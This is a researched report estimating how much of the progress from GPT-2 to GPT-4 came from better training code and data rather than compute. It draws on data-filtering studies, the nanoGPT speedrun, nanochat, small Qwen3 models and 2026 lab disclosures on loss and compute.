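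Li's team trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages and half examples of the kind of text they wanted more of. The examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by GPT-4, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier, a small program called fastText, learned which words and pairs of words distinguish the two halves, then scored every page in the collection. The team kept the top 10% of pages. After all the steps, 3.8 trillion tokens remained, less than 2% of the original text.

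In theory, a perfect classifier would give a page the score

score = p(page | wanted text) / (p(page | wanted text) + p(page | ordinary web))

so a page ranks highly if it resembles the wanted text and also differs from the ordinary web.

With a 7-billion-parameter network and 280 billion tokens, the choice of classifier alone moved the MMLU score from 35% to 44%. Li and colleagues' model, trained on 280 billion tokens of their best dataset, scored five points higher on MMLU than Llama 2 7B, which used seven times as much compute. A longer run reached 64%, compared with 66% for Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. A sevenfold gain in compute efficiency would be 17% of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 on a log scale.

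*FineWeb-Edu*, another filtered dataset, gives a similar number. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how it was made. Llama 3 70B rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, a small model trained to imitate those ratings scored 15 trillion tokens, and pages rated at least 3 were kept. A 1.7-billion-parameter model needed 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu to reach 33.6% on MMLU, compared with about 300 billion tokens of Matrix, a rival dataset. This eightfold reduction would be 18% of the gap, though 33.6% isn't far above chance.

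These savings are relative to other datasets of 2023 and 2024, not to WebText, and they came too late for GPT-4. OpenAI had already used a quality classifier for GPT-3, with Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as examples of good text. When Li's team used similar examples, the average score on 22 tests was 37.5, hardly better than the 36.9 from a dataset without a quality classifier. Their new examples raised it to 41.0. Much of the progress in filtering may have happened after OpenAI trained GPT-4, though it is not known how well OpenAI's private filters worked in 2022.

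### Does better text still help in a large run?

The two researchers who compared code and text warn that data may matter less at larger scales. Their biggest runs used a hundredth of GPT-2's compute and about a two-millionth of GPT-4's. Useless pages harm a small network more, because they take up capacity it needs for useful ones. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run must repeat it many times. This problem is worse for current frontier models, which developers train on up to a hundred times more text than the compute-optimal ratio published in 2022, because smaller networks are cheaper to run. The researchers also think better code helped mainly by making large amounts of compute usable, which their experiment couldn't measure.

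Li's results suggest that the advantage of good text lasts well beyond 10¹⁹ FLOP. Ten datasets ranked almost the same at 2.8 billion parameters as at 6.9 billion, with a correlation of 0.98. The longest run, with 2.6 trillion tokens, took about 10²³ FLOP, or a hundred times GPT-2's compute, and still saved a lot of compute compared with Llama 3.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, looked for the point at which filtering stops helping. They took random samples of Common Crawl, filtered them in several ways, and trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, repeating the text as often as it helped. On the smallest sample (670 million tokens), the unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with enough compute and at least 330 million parameters. The larger models even improved when the team added web pages with their words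 in random order. A shuffled sentence about Paris still contains "France" and "capital", so the model can learn that the words are related.

But the larger the collection of text, the more compute it takes for unfiltered text to beat filtered text. For the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that the unfiltered text would beat a moderately filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 50,000 times GPT-4's compute, so filtering should still have been worthwhile for GPT-4. The projection is a large extrapolation, since the largest sample had only 10 billion tokens.

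GPT-4 was probably also trained before repetition became a serious obstacle. Filling a run of 13 trillion tokens from Li's 3.8-trillion-token dataset would have taken between three and four passes. Earlier research cited by Mohri's team found that returns from repeated text start to diminish after about four. Much heavier repetition does cause problems. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), one pass over unfiltered text gave better results than 32 passes over strictly filtered text, and something in between was probably better than either.

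OpenWebText would have been far too small for GPT-4's training run, which would have gone through its 9 billion tokens more than 1,400 times. It was large enough for the experiment with seven datasets, in which a balanced model at the largest budget needs about 6 billion tokens. The share formula counts GPT-4's larger quantity of text as compute, so part of the 71% could be credited to data instead.

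### Better test scores without better prediction

Data's contribution also depends on whether one measures loss or test scores. *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data and not algorithms*, a comment on the MIT ablations, compares that study's earlier total gain of 6,930 with the 22,000 from the regression on past models. If better data's contribution were limited to the ratio between these figures, it would be at most a factor of 3.2 in 11 years. But both figures are based on loss, and better data seems especially likely to improve scores on other tests.

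In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained 350-million-parameter models on text that quality classifiers had selected with varying strictness. Stricter selection generally improved scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. But the models often became worse at predicting the text that had served as the example of quality, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The classifier had picked pages unlike the ordinary web, and these happened to resemble exam questions. Using the ARC-Easy questions themselves as the example of quality improved ARC-Easy scores the most.

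So part of the 12-fold gain from data may come from text that is closer to the tests. The gain is still real, since people want models that can answer questions, but its size depends on which questions they ask. In *SmolLM2* (2025), FineWeb-Edu gave better results than Li's dataset on MMLU and ARC but worse results on HellaSwag, so the choice of tests can change which dataset looks better.

Giles Thomas, a programmer, found the same mismatch between loss and usefulness with almost identical code in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026). He wrote his own version of the smallest GPT-2 and trained it on 3.2 billion tokens of FineWeb, the dataset that FineWeb-Edu was selected from. He measured the models' loss on FineWeb pages they hadn't seen, then fine-tuned each model on instructions and had GPT-5.5 grade its answers out of 100.

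| Model | Loss | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 | 3.50 | 26 |
| Thomas's model with the lowest loss | 3.42 | 18 |
| An earlier model of his, FineWeb | 3.94 | 9 |
| An earlier model of his, FineWeb-Edu | 4.17 | 17 |

The scores come from a version of the test that was corrected after ChatGPT found a bug. OpenAI's model still scored higher than all of Thomas's models of this size, even those that predicted text better. The last two rows are the clearest evidence about data. Switching to educational text made the loss worse but nearly doubled the instruction score.

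The comparison with OpenAI's model is harder to interpret because the training text isn't the only difference. Thomas lists several others. OpenAI's network uses the same weights for reading tokens and for predicting them, which reduces its size from 163 million parameters to 124 million. OpenAI may have used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, though Thomas's own model with dropout did poorly. The FineWeb test also favours models trained on FineWeb. Differences between machines are an unlikely cause, since Thomas (2026) found in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* that two runs on different machines, more than a month apart, produced bit-for-bit identical weights.

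Thomas first suspected the length of training. From incomplete information, he estimates that OpenAI went through WebText about 42 times. For the smallest model, that would mean about a hundred times the compute of his own runs. He doubled the training, once with new text and once by repeating the old text. Both lowered the loss to about 3.33, but the instruction scores rose by only about a point, which is within the noise of the grading. Thomas calls the result inconclusive, since doubling the training can't rule out an effect from increasing it a hundredfold. In the fourth part of the series, he was still looking for the cause, this time in the use of dropout during fine-tuning.

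### Is a short filtering script small code?

Someone who believes short code is powerful could also credit it with the gains from filtering, because the program that trains a classifier and applies it to web pages may be no longer than the one that trains the model. If data preparation counts as code, the shares from the experiment with seven datasets add up to 29%, or 23% with the joint gain.

The script is only useful with data and other models, though. Li's team needed 370 terabytes of compressed web pages and a set of good examples, many of them written by a model that was itself expensive to train. FineWeb-Edu also needed Llama 3 70B to produce the ratings. Training that model on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the six-operations rule, or 6,000 times GPT-2's compute. Running the classifier over FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on H100 chips. At the speed of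 Li's training runs, that much chip time would be enough to train a model with nine times GPT-2's compute.

Karpathy expects this dependence to continue. In the 2024 passage on a "perfect training set" that Willison reproduces, he writes that models must get larger before they can get smaller. The web mixes demonstrations of thinking with facts that a model has to memorise, and only a capable model can rewrite so much text into a better form. He compares the process to a staircase, in which each model helps make the training data for the next.

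If he is right, a small model trained on such data owes part of its ability to the compute used for larger, earlier models. In the share formula, that compute counts as a gain from better text, because C covers only final training runs. So the 19% attributed to data includes some gains from large-scale compute, at least for datasets where large models chose the pages.

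## GPT-2 trained again with modern methods

A more direct test of the claim about code is to retrain an old model at the same size with modern methods and measure the improvement. Karpathy did this in 2022 with a 1989 network that read handwritten digits from envelopes. His copy of the original misread 4.1% of the test digits. He then updated the loss, the optimizer and the activation function, added dropout, and randomly shifted the training images by small amounts. With the same network size and the same images, the error rate fell to 1.6%, a reduction of about 60%. Karpathy concluded that going much further would take more data and a bigger network.

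Programmers have since rebuilt GPT-2 in a similar way, but they usually set a target for the model's quality and try to reach it as cheaply as possible.

### The speedrun

The best-documented effort is a public competition to train a model as good as the smallest GPT-2 in the least time. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), everyone uses eight H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on pages from the FineWeb dataset that the model hasn't trained on. Entrants may change the network, the optimizer and the settings, but not the stream of training text, so the competition is close to a pure test of training code. Because results vary from run to run, anyone who changes the learning method must repeat the run often enough to show that the average loss meets the target.

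Training took 45 minutes with Karpathy's llm.c in May 2024. Two years later, the time had fallen to 79.7 seconds. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) reports that the company's automated research system lowered it to 77.5 seconds, which is 35 times faster than llm.c.

Five early records brought the largest savings:

| Date | Minutes before | Minutes after | Main change |
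|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 45 | 31.4 | Better learning rate, rotary position encoding |
| October 2024 | 31.4 | 24.9 | The Muon optimizer |
| October 2024 | 22.3 | 15.2 | New activation function, normalization inside the attention step, some weights starting at zero |
| November 2024 | 10.8 | 8.2 | Extra connections that carry early information straight to later layers |
| November 2024 | 7.2 | 5.0 | Longer stretches of text, with a faster attention program |

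Together these five made training five times faster, and dozens of smaller records made it another seven times faster. METR (2026) counted 82 records by April 2026 and found that none since the 19th had saved more than 8%. METR estimates that each 1% improvement took very roughly 16 hours of human work, based on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model. METR also let AI agents spend up to $10,000 per run trying to improve a record from March 2026, and the best agent gained about 1.5%.

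*modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes three Yale classmates' work on a late record. They tried a couple of dozen approaches, most of which made things worse. Halving the width of the small network inside each layer saved 13 seconds but raised the loss by 0.04, which was far too much. Several newer optimizers failed because they rely on slow-moving averages, and a run of about 1,500 steps ends before those averages settle.

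The change that worked modified the output of attention, part of which only repeats information the network already has about the current token. The students subtracted that part and let each attention head learn how much to subtract. This took about 15 lines of code and 36 new weights. It lowered the loss just enough for them to drop 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps, saving about 0.6 seconds. Without the new code, the model missed the target when they dropped those steps. Muon's central function is about as short, but introducing Muon cut the training time by a fifth.

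Most of the speedup came from ideas that already existed. METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records, which together gave a 31-fold speedup, by the origin of their main idea. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted techniques 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the competition 1.6-fold. Some of the borrowed ideas are older than GPT-4, but many, including Muon, are not. The 35-fold speedup therefore includes several years of progress that GPT-4's developers didn't have.

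### Fewer operations or faster ones

A rises only when training takes fewer operations, not when the operations run faster. The number of training tokens gives a first indication of which happened here. llm.c needed 10 billion tokens. According to Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7*, the program needed 1.7 billion when the record stood at 7.8 minutes. Time and tokens had both fallen almost sixfold. By October 2025, tokens were down 14-fold, to 0.73 billion, and time was down 19-fold.

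*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used AI models to estimate the number of operations behind each record. Nearly all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Everything else, including faster software and lower numerical precision, made training only about 1.1 times faster from 2024 to 2026.

That is a net figure. Three records in late 2024 came mainly from faster execution: spreading Muon's calculations over all the chips (15.2 to 13.1 minutes), a new version of PyTorch (13.1 to 12.0) and storing intermediate results as 16-bit numbers (8.2 to 7.8). Together these three made training about 1.3 times as fast, so other changes must have made the chips less efficient. There was also little left to gain, because llm.c already used FlashAttention and other carefully optimized programs.

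Faster execution matters much more over the longer period since 2019. METR cites an estimate by Whitfill that training on fixed hardware has become 707 times faster since the original GPT-2, including the gains from FlashAttention and 16-bit numbers. Even if all of that counted as A, methods would explain 42% of the gap. Counting only operations, Whitfill and Gundlach both find an improvement of about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year.

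Gundlach's figure is 1.61. Over the 49 months between GPT-2 and GPT-4 that gives

A = 1.61^(49/12) ≈ 7

share of the gap = log 7 / (log 7 + log 10,000) = 0.85 / 4.85 ≈ 17%

His MIT team's ablations predict a gain of only 2.85 for 2019 to 2023, or 10% of the gap. He suspects that some speedrun tricks work only for small models or this particular target, and that the ablations missed some inventions.

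The small size of the models limits this evidence. By the six-operations rule, the October 2025 record took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 1/2,000 of the compute used to train the full GPT-2. However, the speedup was similar in a second track of the competition, which trains a model of 350 million parameters. Training time on that track fell from 5.8 hours to 24.5 minutes by April 2025, a 14-fold speedup, compared with 15-fold on the small track at that point.

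At 1.5 billion parameters the evidence is older and less favourable. Jordan and colleagues scaled up the October 2024 code, which was then about 3.5 times faster than llm.c on the small model. Matching GPT-2's HellaSwag score cost $233, compared with $576 for llm.c, a 2.5-fold gain. The gain may be smaller partly because it was measured with a test score instead of the loss, but Jordan and colleagues also concede that some of the methods are unlikely to work in larger models.

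### GPT-2 for less than $100

Karpathy's nanochat is meant to match the largest GPT-2, the version this report compares with GPT-4. The target is GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests and is scaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 1. According to Willison's *nanochat*, the first release needed about 12 hours on eight H100s, at around $24 an hour, to do slightly better than GPT-2.

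By January 2026, nanochat, a program of around 1,000 lines, could train a model to GPT-2's level in 3.04 hours. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, puts the cost at $73, about 600 times less than the $43,000 that OpenAI's run would have cost in 2019. In February, a slightly larger network, eight-bit numbers and bigger batches cut the time to 2.76 hours. By June the record was 1.65 hours, according to lzwjava (2026), in *NanoChat Training Summary and Status*. At the same hourly price, that run would cost about $40, less than a thousandth of the 2019 cost.

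Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data but does not say how much each contributed. A rough split is possible because he had already trained a full-size GPT-2 with llm.c in 2024 for $672.

Gundlach breaks down the fall in training cost up to that run. The price of a given amount of computing had fallen about tenfold, and the new run needed about a third of the operations. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 on roughly 100 billion tokens by repeating a much smaller dataset about ten times, while Karpathy matched GPT-2's HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of about two mainly to keeping the chips busier.

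The later step, from llm.c to nanochat, is easier to analyse because both programs ran on eight H100s and used FineWeb-Edu. The time fell from about 24 hours to 3.04, and nearly all of that eightfold saving should come from the program and its settings. The hourly price also fell slightly. Karpathy started nanochat as a plain Transformer with AdamW, then adopted many changes from the speedrun, including Muon and a table of extra token weights that adds about 150 million parameters but almost no computation. He also limited attention in three of every four layers to the most recent 1,024 tokens.

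Since the factors multiply, their shares of the 600-fold fall are again logarithmic:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 12× | 39% |
| Better use of the chips, up to 2024 | 2× | 12% |
| Better text and less repetition | 3× | 17% |
| Better training code, 2024 to 2026 | 8× | 32% |

These numbers are rough. Gundlach warns that the prices and the number of passes through GPT-2's text could each be wrong by a factor of four. He also takes the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second, about twice what the chip can do in ordinary 16-bit training. Using the lower speed would halve the hardware factor to 6 and double the factor for better use of the chips to 4, leaving the last two rows unchanged. The eightfold figure is also rough because llm.c and nanochat had to match GPT-2 on different benchmarks, HellaSwag for llm.c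 and CORE for nanochat.

The row for text also combines the effects of having more text and having better text. Gundlach thinks that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more cheaply just by collecting more text of the same quality and repeating it less. That would be a better training recipe, but it wouldn't improve the quality of the text as filtering does in the filtering experiments.

Cheaper and busier chips drop out of the share formula, which leaves a factor of 3 for data and 8 for code:

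A = 3 × 8 = 24

share of the gap = log 24 / (log 24 + log 10,000) = 1.38 / 5.38 ≈ 26%

Code contributes 17 points of this and data contributes 9. A separate check gives about the same total. Eight H100s running at half their 16-bit peak for 3.04 hours perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, 23 times fewer than GPT-2's 10²¹.

But these gains took almost seven years to accumulate, and the eightfold gain in code came after GPT-4. At an even pace, the recipe would have improved about 6.5-fold by March 2023, so code and data together would explain 17% of the gap. The even pace is an assumption, and it may overstate code's contribution. In 2024 llm.c was still training a network very close to the original GPT-2, and Gundlach's accounting explains the fall in cost up to that point without any improvement to the network.

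### The same compute, spent on a better model

All of these runs reach GPT-2's quality at lower cost. Each run stops once it matches GPT-2, so they can't show how close to GPT-4 better code would bring a model trained with GPT-2's compute.

If the 24-fold compute saving holds at larger scale, training with the 2026 recipe on GPT-2's full 10²¹ FLOP would be like training with the 2019 recipe on 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than a tenth of GPT-3's compute and about 1/800 of GPT-4's, so the new model should be far less capable than GPT-4 and probably less capable than GPT-3.

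Scores from the data-filtering experiments support the same conclusion. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU with about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Li's 280-billion-token model reached about 51% with 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. A straight line between these two results, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives about 38% at 10²¹ FLOP.

On this estimate, a 2024 recipe at GPT-2's compute recovers about 6 of the 54 points between GPT-2's score and GPT-4's. The line joins two different datasets, and MMLU scores don't rise smoothly with compute, so the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower. A recipe from late 2026 would probably score above 38%, but it would need to score nearly 50 points above that to match GPT-4. Li's longer run, with about a hundred times GPT-2's compute, reached only 64%.

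### Small models that match GPT-4 on some tests

People who attribute the gap to training code often point to small modern models. Some with about 4 billion parameters or fewer now match or beat the original GPT-4 on particular tests, and a few of these are smaller than GPT-2. Such results can make compute look almost irrelevant.

Alibaba's Qwen3 family, released in 2025, shows why this doesn't follow. Its smallest member has 0.6 billion parameters, less than half of GPT-2's number, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens:

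training compute = 6 × (0.6 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about 130 times the compute used to train GPT-2. The model needs little storage and little compute to run, but its training compute was large by the standards of 2019.

| | Parameters | Training compute | Multiple of GPT-2's compute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 10²¹ FLOP | 1 | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 130 | 52.8% |
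| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 860 | 73.0% |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 20,000 | 86.4% |

The Qwen3 scores are for the models before post-training. Even with 860 times GPT-2's compute, the 4-billion-parameter version scores 13 points below GPT-4 on MMLU. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scores 54%, compared with about 42% for the original GPT-4. After post-training, it can also reason at length before answering, which brings it to about 56% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4 scored about 36%. Part of that improvement comes from the compute the model uses while answering.

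Qwen3-4B beats GPT-4 in mathematics with about a twenty-fourth of its training compute. This is a large gain in efficiency, but it came two years after GPT-4, and better methods don't explain all of it. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text, and it post-trained the small Qwen3 models partly by distillation from the large ones. The largest Qwen3 uses 22 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 36 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 5,000 times GPT-2's compute. The six-operations estimate for Qwen3-4B leaves out the compute used to train these other models.

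Alibaba can spread the cost of a large model over many smaller ones, so each smaller model's cost should include a share of it, but not all of it. A developer in 2019 with the Qwen3 training code, but only GPT-2's budget and no larger model to learn from, could not have trained even the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

Small models are weakest at remembering facts. On SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of short factual questions that must be answered from memory, Google's Gemma 3 gets 4% right with 4 billion parameters and 10% with 27 billion, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 successor to GPT-4, gets about 38%. A model can apply one method for solving equations to any number of problems, but each unrelated fact takes up more space in its weights. This may be why Qwen3-4B is ahead of GPT-4 in mathematics but behind it on MMLU, where many questions depend on specialised knowledge. Web search would give a small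 model many of the missing facts, but the original GPT-4 took these tests without it.

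## What AI laboratories have disclosed about their own models

Outside researchers have to estimate how much compute a leading model took, and they can't see its training code. The companies that build these models know both, and could measure the compute-equivalent gain directly by running an old recipe and a new one on the same chips. For years they published almost nothing of this kind. Then, between October and December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released figures or explanations of their recent progress. Most of this concerns models newer than GPT-4, so it is only indirect evidence about the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

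### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reports the pretraining loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. He argues that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text, and that the quality of those predictions is therefore the thing to track. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training.

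| Model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A 2026 model | about 0.76 | 47% |

The right-hand column gives the typical probability, which is e raised to minus the loss. Small differences in it multiply over a passage, so for 100 tokens of real code, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the passage about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does. Pachocki writes that a model at this level began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further large changes in ability at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would reach one half.

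Only the first two rows fall within the period between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and they cover just the end of it. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI gives no compute figure for either model, so nobody outside the company can say how much of that drop came from a larger training run.

The same problem affects the whole curve, because it plots loss against date. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the release but wrote that he would love to see the same plot with training compute on the x-axis. That plot would make the compute-equivalent gain easy to read.

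### The fall since early 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives METR's range as four to ten. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the slower rate and six months at the faster one.

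If a few new ideas caused a sudden improvement like this, it could be the best evidence so far for the power of training code. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In that case, the company applied a backlog of improvements in one new run, then used compute it had been unable to exploit before. gw calls this the explanation to beat and thinks METR should have included it. gw attributes the improvement to both methods and compute but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

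The philosopher Toby Ord objected that part of the fall could also reflect a different mix of training data, since the test consists of code and newer models train with more emphasis on code. Vladimir Ivanov tested a similar possibility on models with public weights in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured their loss on code, on web text and on a miscellaneous collection, and the three results correlated strongly. This weakens the objection, though OpenAI's training mix could have shifted more than those of the companies he studied.

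Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that the test set is small. He passes on a more specific concern about tokenizers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o switched to o200k. The loss is an average per token, so if a new tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict and the average rises even when the model is no worse.

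If o200k produced 5% fewer tokens than GPT-4's tokenizer on OpenAI's test code (an invented figure) and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o's published loss of about 0.904 would correspond to 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. The apparent standstill after GPT-4 would then be an improvement more than half as large as the previous one. This problem does not affect the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because they shared a tokenizer.

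Capability indices also show no comparable acceleration in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested a reason on December 5. The loss measures one prediction at a time, while a model taking a test can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and models differ in how well they use those extra tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

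Outsiders would need each model's training compute, its loss per character instead of per token, and its loss on text other than code to choose between these explanations. For the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the most useful missing figure is still GPT-2's loss on OpenAI's own code. Even that wouldn't isolate the effect of the training code, because GPT-2's training text probably contained little code.

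### Progress that the loss doesn't measure

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

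Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point with numbers. Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer, and he led the 2020 work at OpenAI on balancing model size and text. His reply to Pachocki sets the losses of several OpenAI models beside their scores on AECI, an Anthropic index that combines different capability tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
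|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss but score 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either of them but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The scores aren't perfectly comparable, because the models took the tests under different settings.

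Training code can't account for all of the 22-point gain. Reinforcement learning needs new code, but it also needs compute and tasks for the model to practise on, and reasoning models use extra compute on every answer.

Pretraining methods can improve even when the loss stays flat. If a company finds a recipe that is five times as compute-efficient and uses it to train a cheaper model with a fifth of the compute, the loss doesn't change. OpenAI may have done something like this with GPT-4o, but the loss curve can't show whether it did without compute figures.

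The timing of past accelerations fits the idea that reinforcement learning caused much of the recent progress. Epoch AI reports faster growth in its own index from April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October of that year. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that only OpenAI accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Many people attribute this second change to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suggests that it may instead be due to Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI.

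Ivanov tried to measure how much progress happens outside the base model, meaning the model as it stands after pretraining. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and measured the loss of the base model behind each one. All the test text was newer than the models' training data, and he adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a straight-line formula:

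capability = constant + (effect of loss) × loss + (effect of time) × release date

Capability here is the score on Epoch AI's index. The effect of time, which captures everything that makes a model better without lowering its base model's loss, was 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as overall progress (interval 35% to 75%).

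The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores, which is good for such a simple one. But it was fitted to only 19 models, and the release date reflects anything that changed over those 18 months, including distillation from stronger models and longer reasoning when a model answers. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed laboratories.

His estimate helps interpret the outside regressions. Ho and colleagues based their sixfold yearly pace for 2023 to 2025 on capability scores, so it includes gains from post-training. Post-training did not raise GPT-4's average exam score, and the reasoning models came later. Extending that pace back to 2019 therefore credits GPT-4 with post-training gains that came only later.

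A rough correction is possible. If 52% of all progress came from outside the base model, and if the sixfold pace counts all of that as better methods, then at most 48% of the pace (in logarithms) can belong to pretraining methods. Over the 49 months between the two models, that gives

A = 6^(0.48 × 49/12) ≈ 34

share of the gap = log 34 / (log 34 + log 10,000) = 1.53 / 5.53 ≈ 28%

The share was 44% without the correction. It would be 17% and 34% at the ends of Ivanov's interval. The calculation mixes closed models with open ones and applies a ratio from 2025 and 2026 to an earlier period, so it deserves less weight than evidence from 2019 to 2023. The calculation also still covers the whole pretraining recipe, including the training text.

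### Under 10²⁶ FLOP

Kaplan's post contains a stronger statement in favour of methods than anything OpenAI published. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. As evidence, he discloses that Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less, for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic confirmed on Twitter that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

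Set against the estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, the limit is strikingly low:

10²⁶ / (2 × 10²⁵) = 5

A Claude model from 2026 may thus have used at most five times the compute of a model from March 2023, and it would be much more capable. To explain more than half of that later gap, methods need a compute-equivalent gain of only a little over five. Spread over three years, this is 1.7-fold a year, which is slower than almost every estimate in the statistical studies. At the sixfold pace, the gain would be about 216 and methods would account for 77%:

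log 216 / (log 216 + log 5) = 2.33 / 3.03 ≈ 77%

Kaplan's claim is therefore believable for the years he discusses, but it doesn't apply to the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4, where compute grew by a factor of about 10,000 instead of five.

Over the two periods combined, from GPT-2 to a Claude model at the 10²⁶ limit, compute grew about 50,000-fold (10,000 × 5). Multiplying the 216-fold gain by the 9.5 from Gundlach's ablations gives a total gain from methods of about 2,000, or 41% of the whole gap. Replacing the 9.5 with the 2024 regression's factor of 70 raises the share to 47%. Compute still accounts for most of the gap since GPT-2 under both estimates, even though methods dominated for three of those years.

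The disclosure also suggests that outsiders have been getting compute wrong. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models, and now thinks some of them fall below the limit. In the formula that Mertens and colleagues used, a threefold error of that kind wrongly credits compute with about 0.38 in log-odds that belongs to methods, which is more than half of the shared progress they found over the whole period they studied. If such errors are common among recent models, the studies have understated recent progress in methods. The compute estimate for GPT-2 is much less likely to be this far off, because its hardware and running time are known.

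Kaplan says the limit holds for "most" models, so, as Nesov points out, Anthropic's largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov also guesses that one of the smaller models learned partly from Mythos 5. If so, its own training compute leaves out some of the compute that contributed to its abilities, as with the small Qwen3 models.

Kaplan also does not break down "algorithmic progress", which may include better text and reinforcement learning. His statement therefore supports the recipe reading for recent years, but not the code-only reading.

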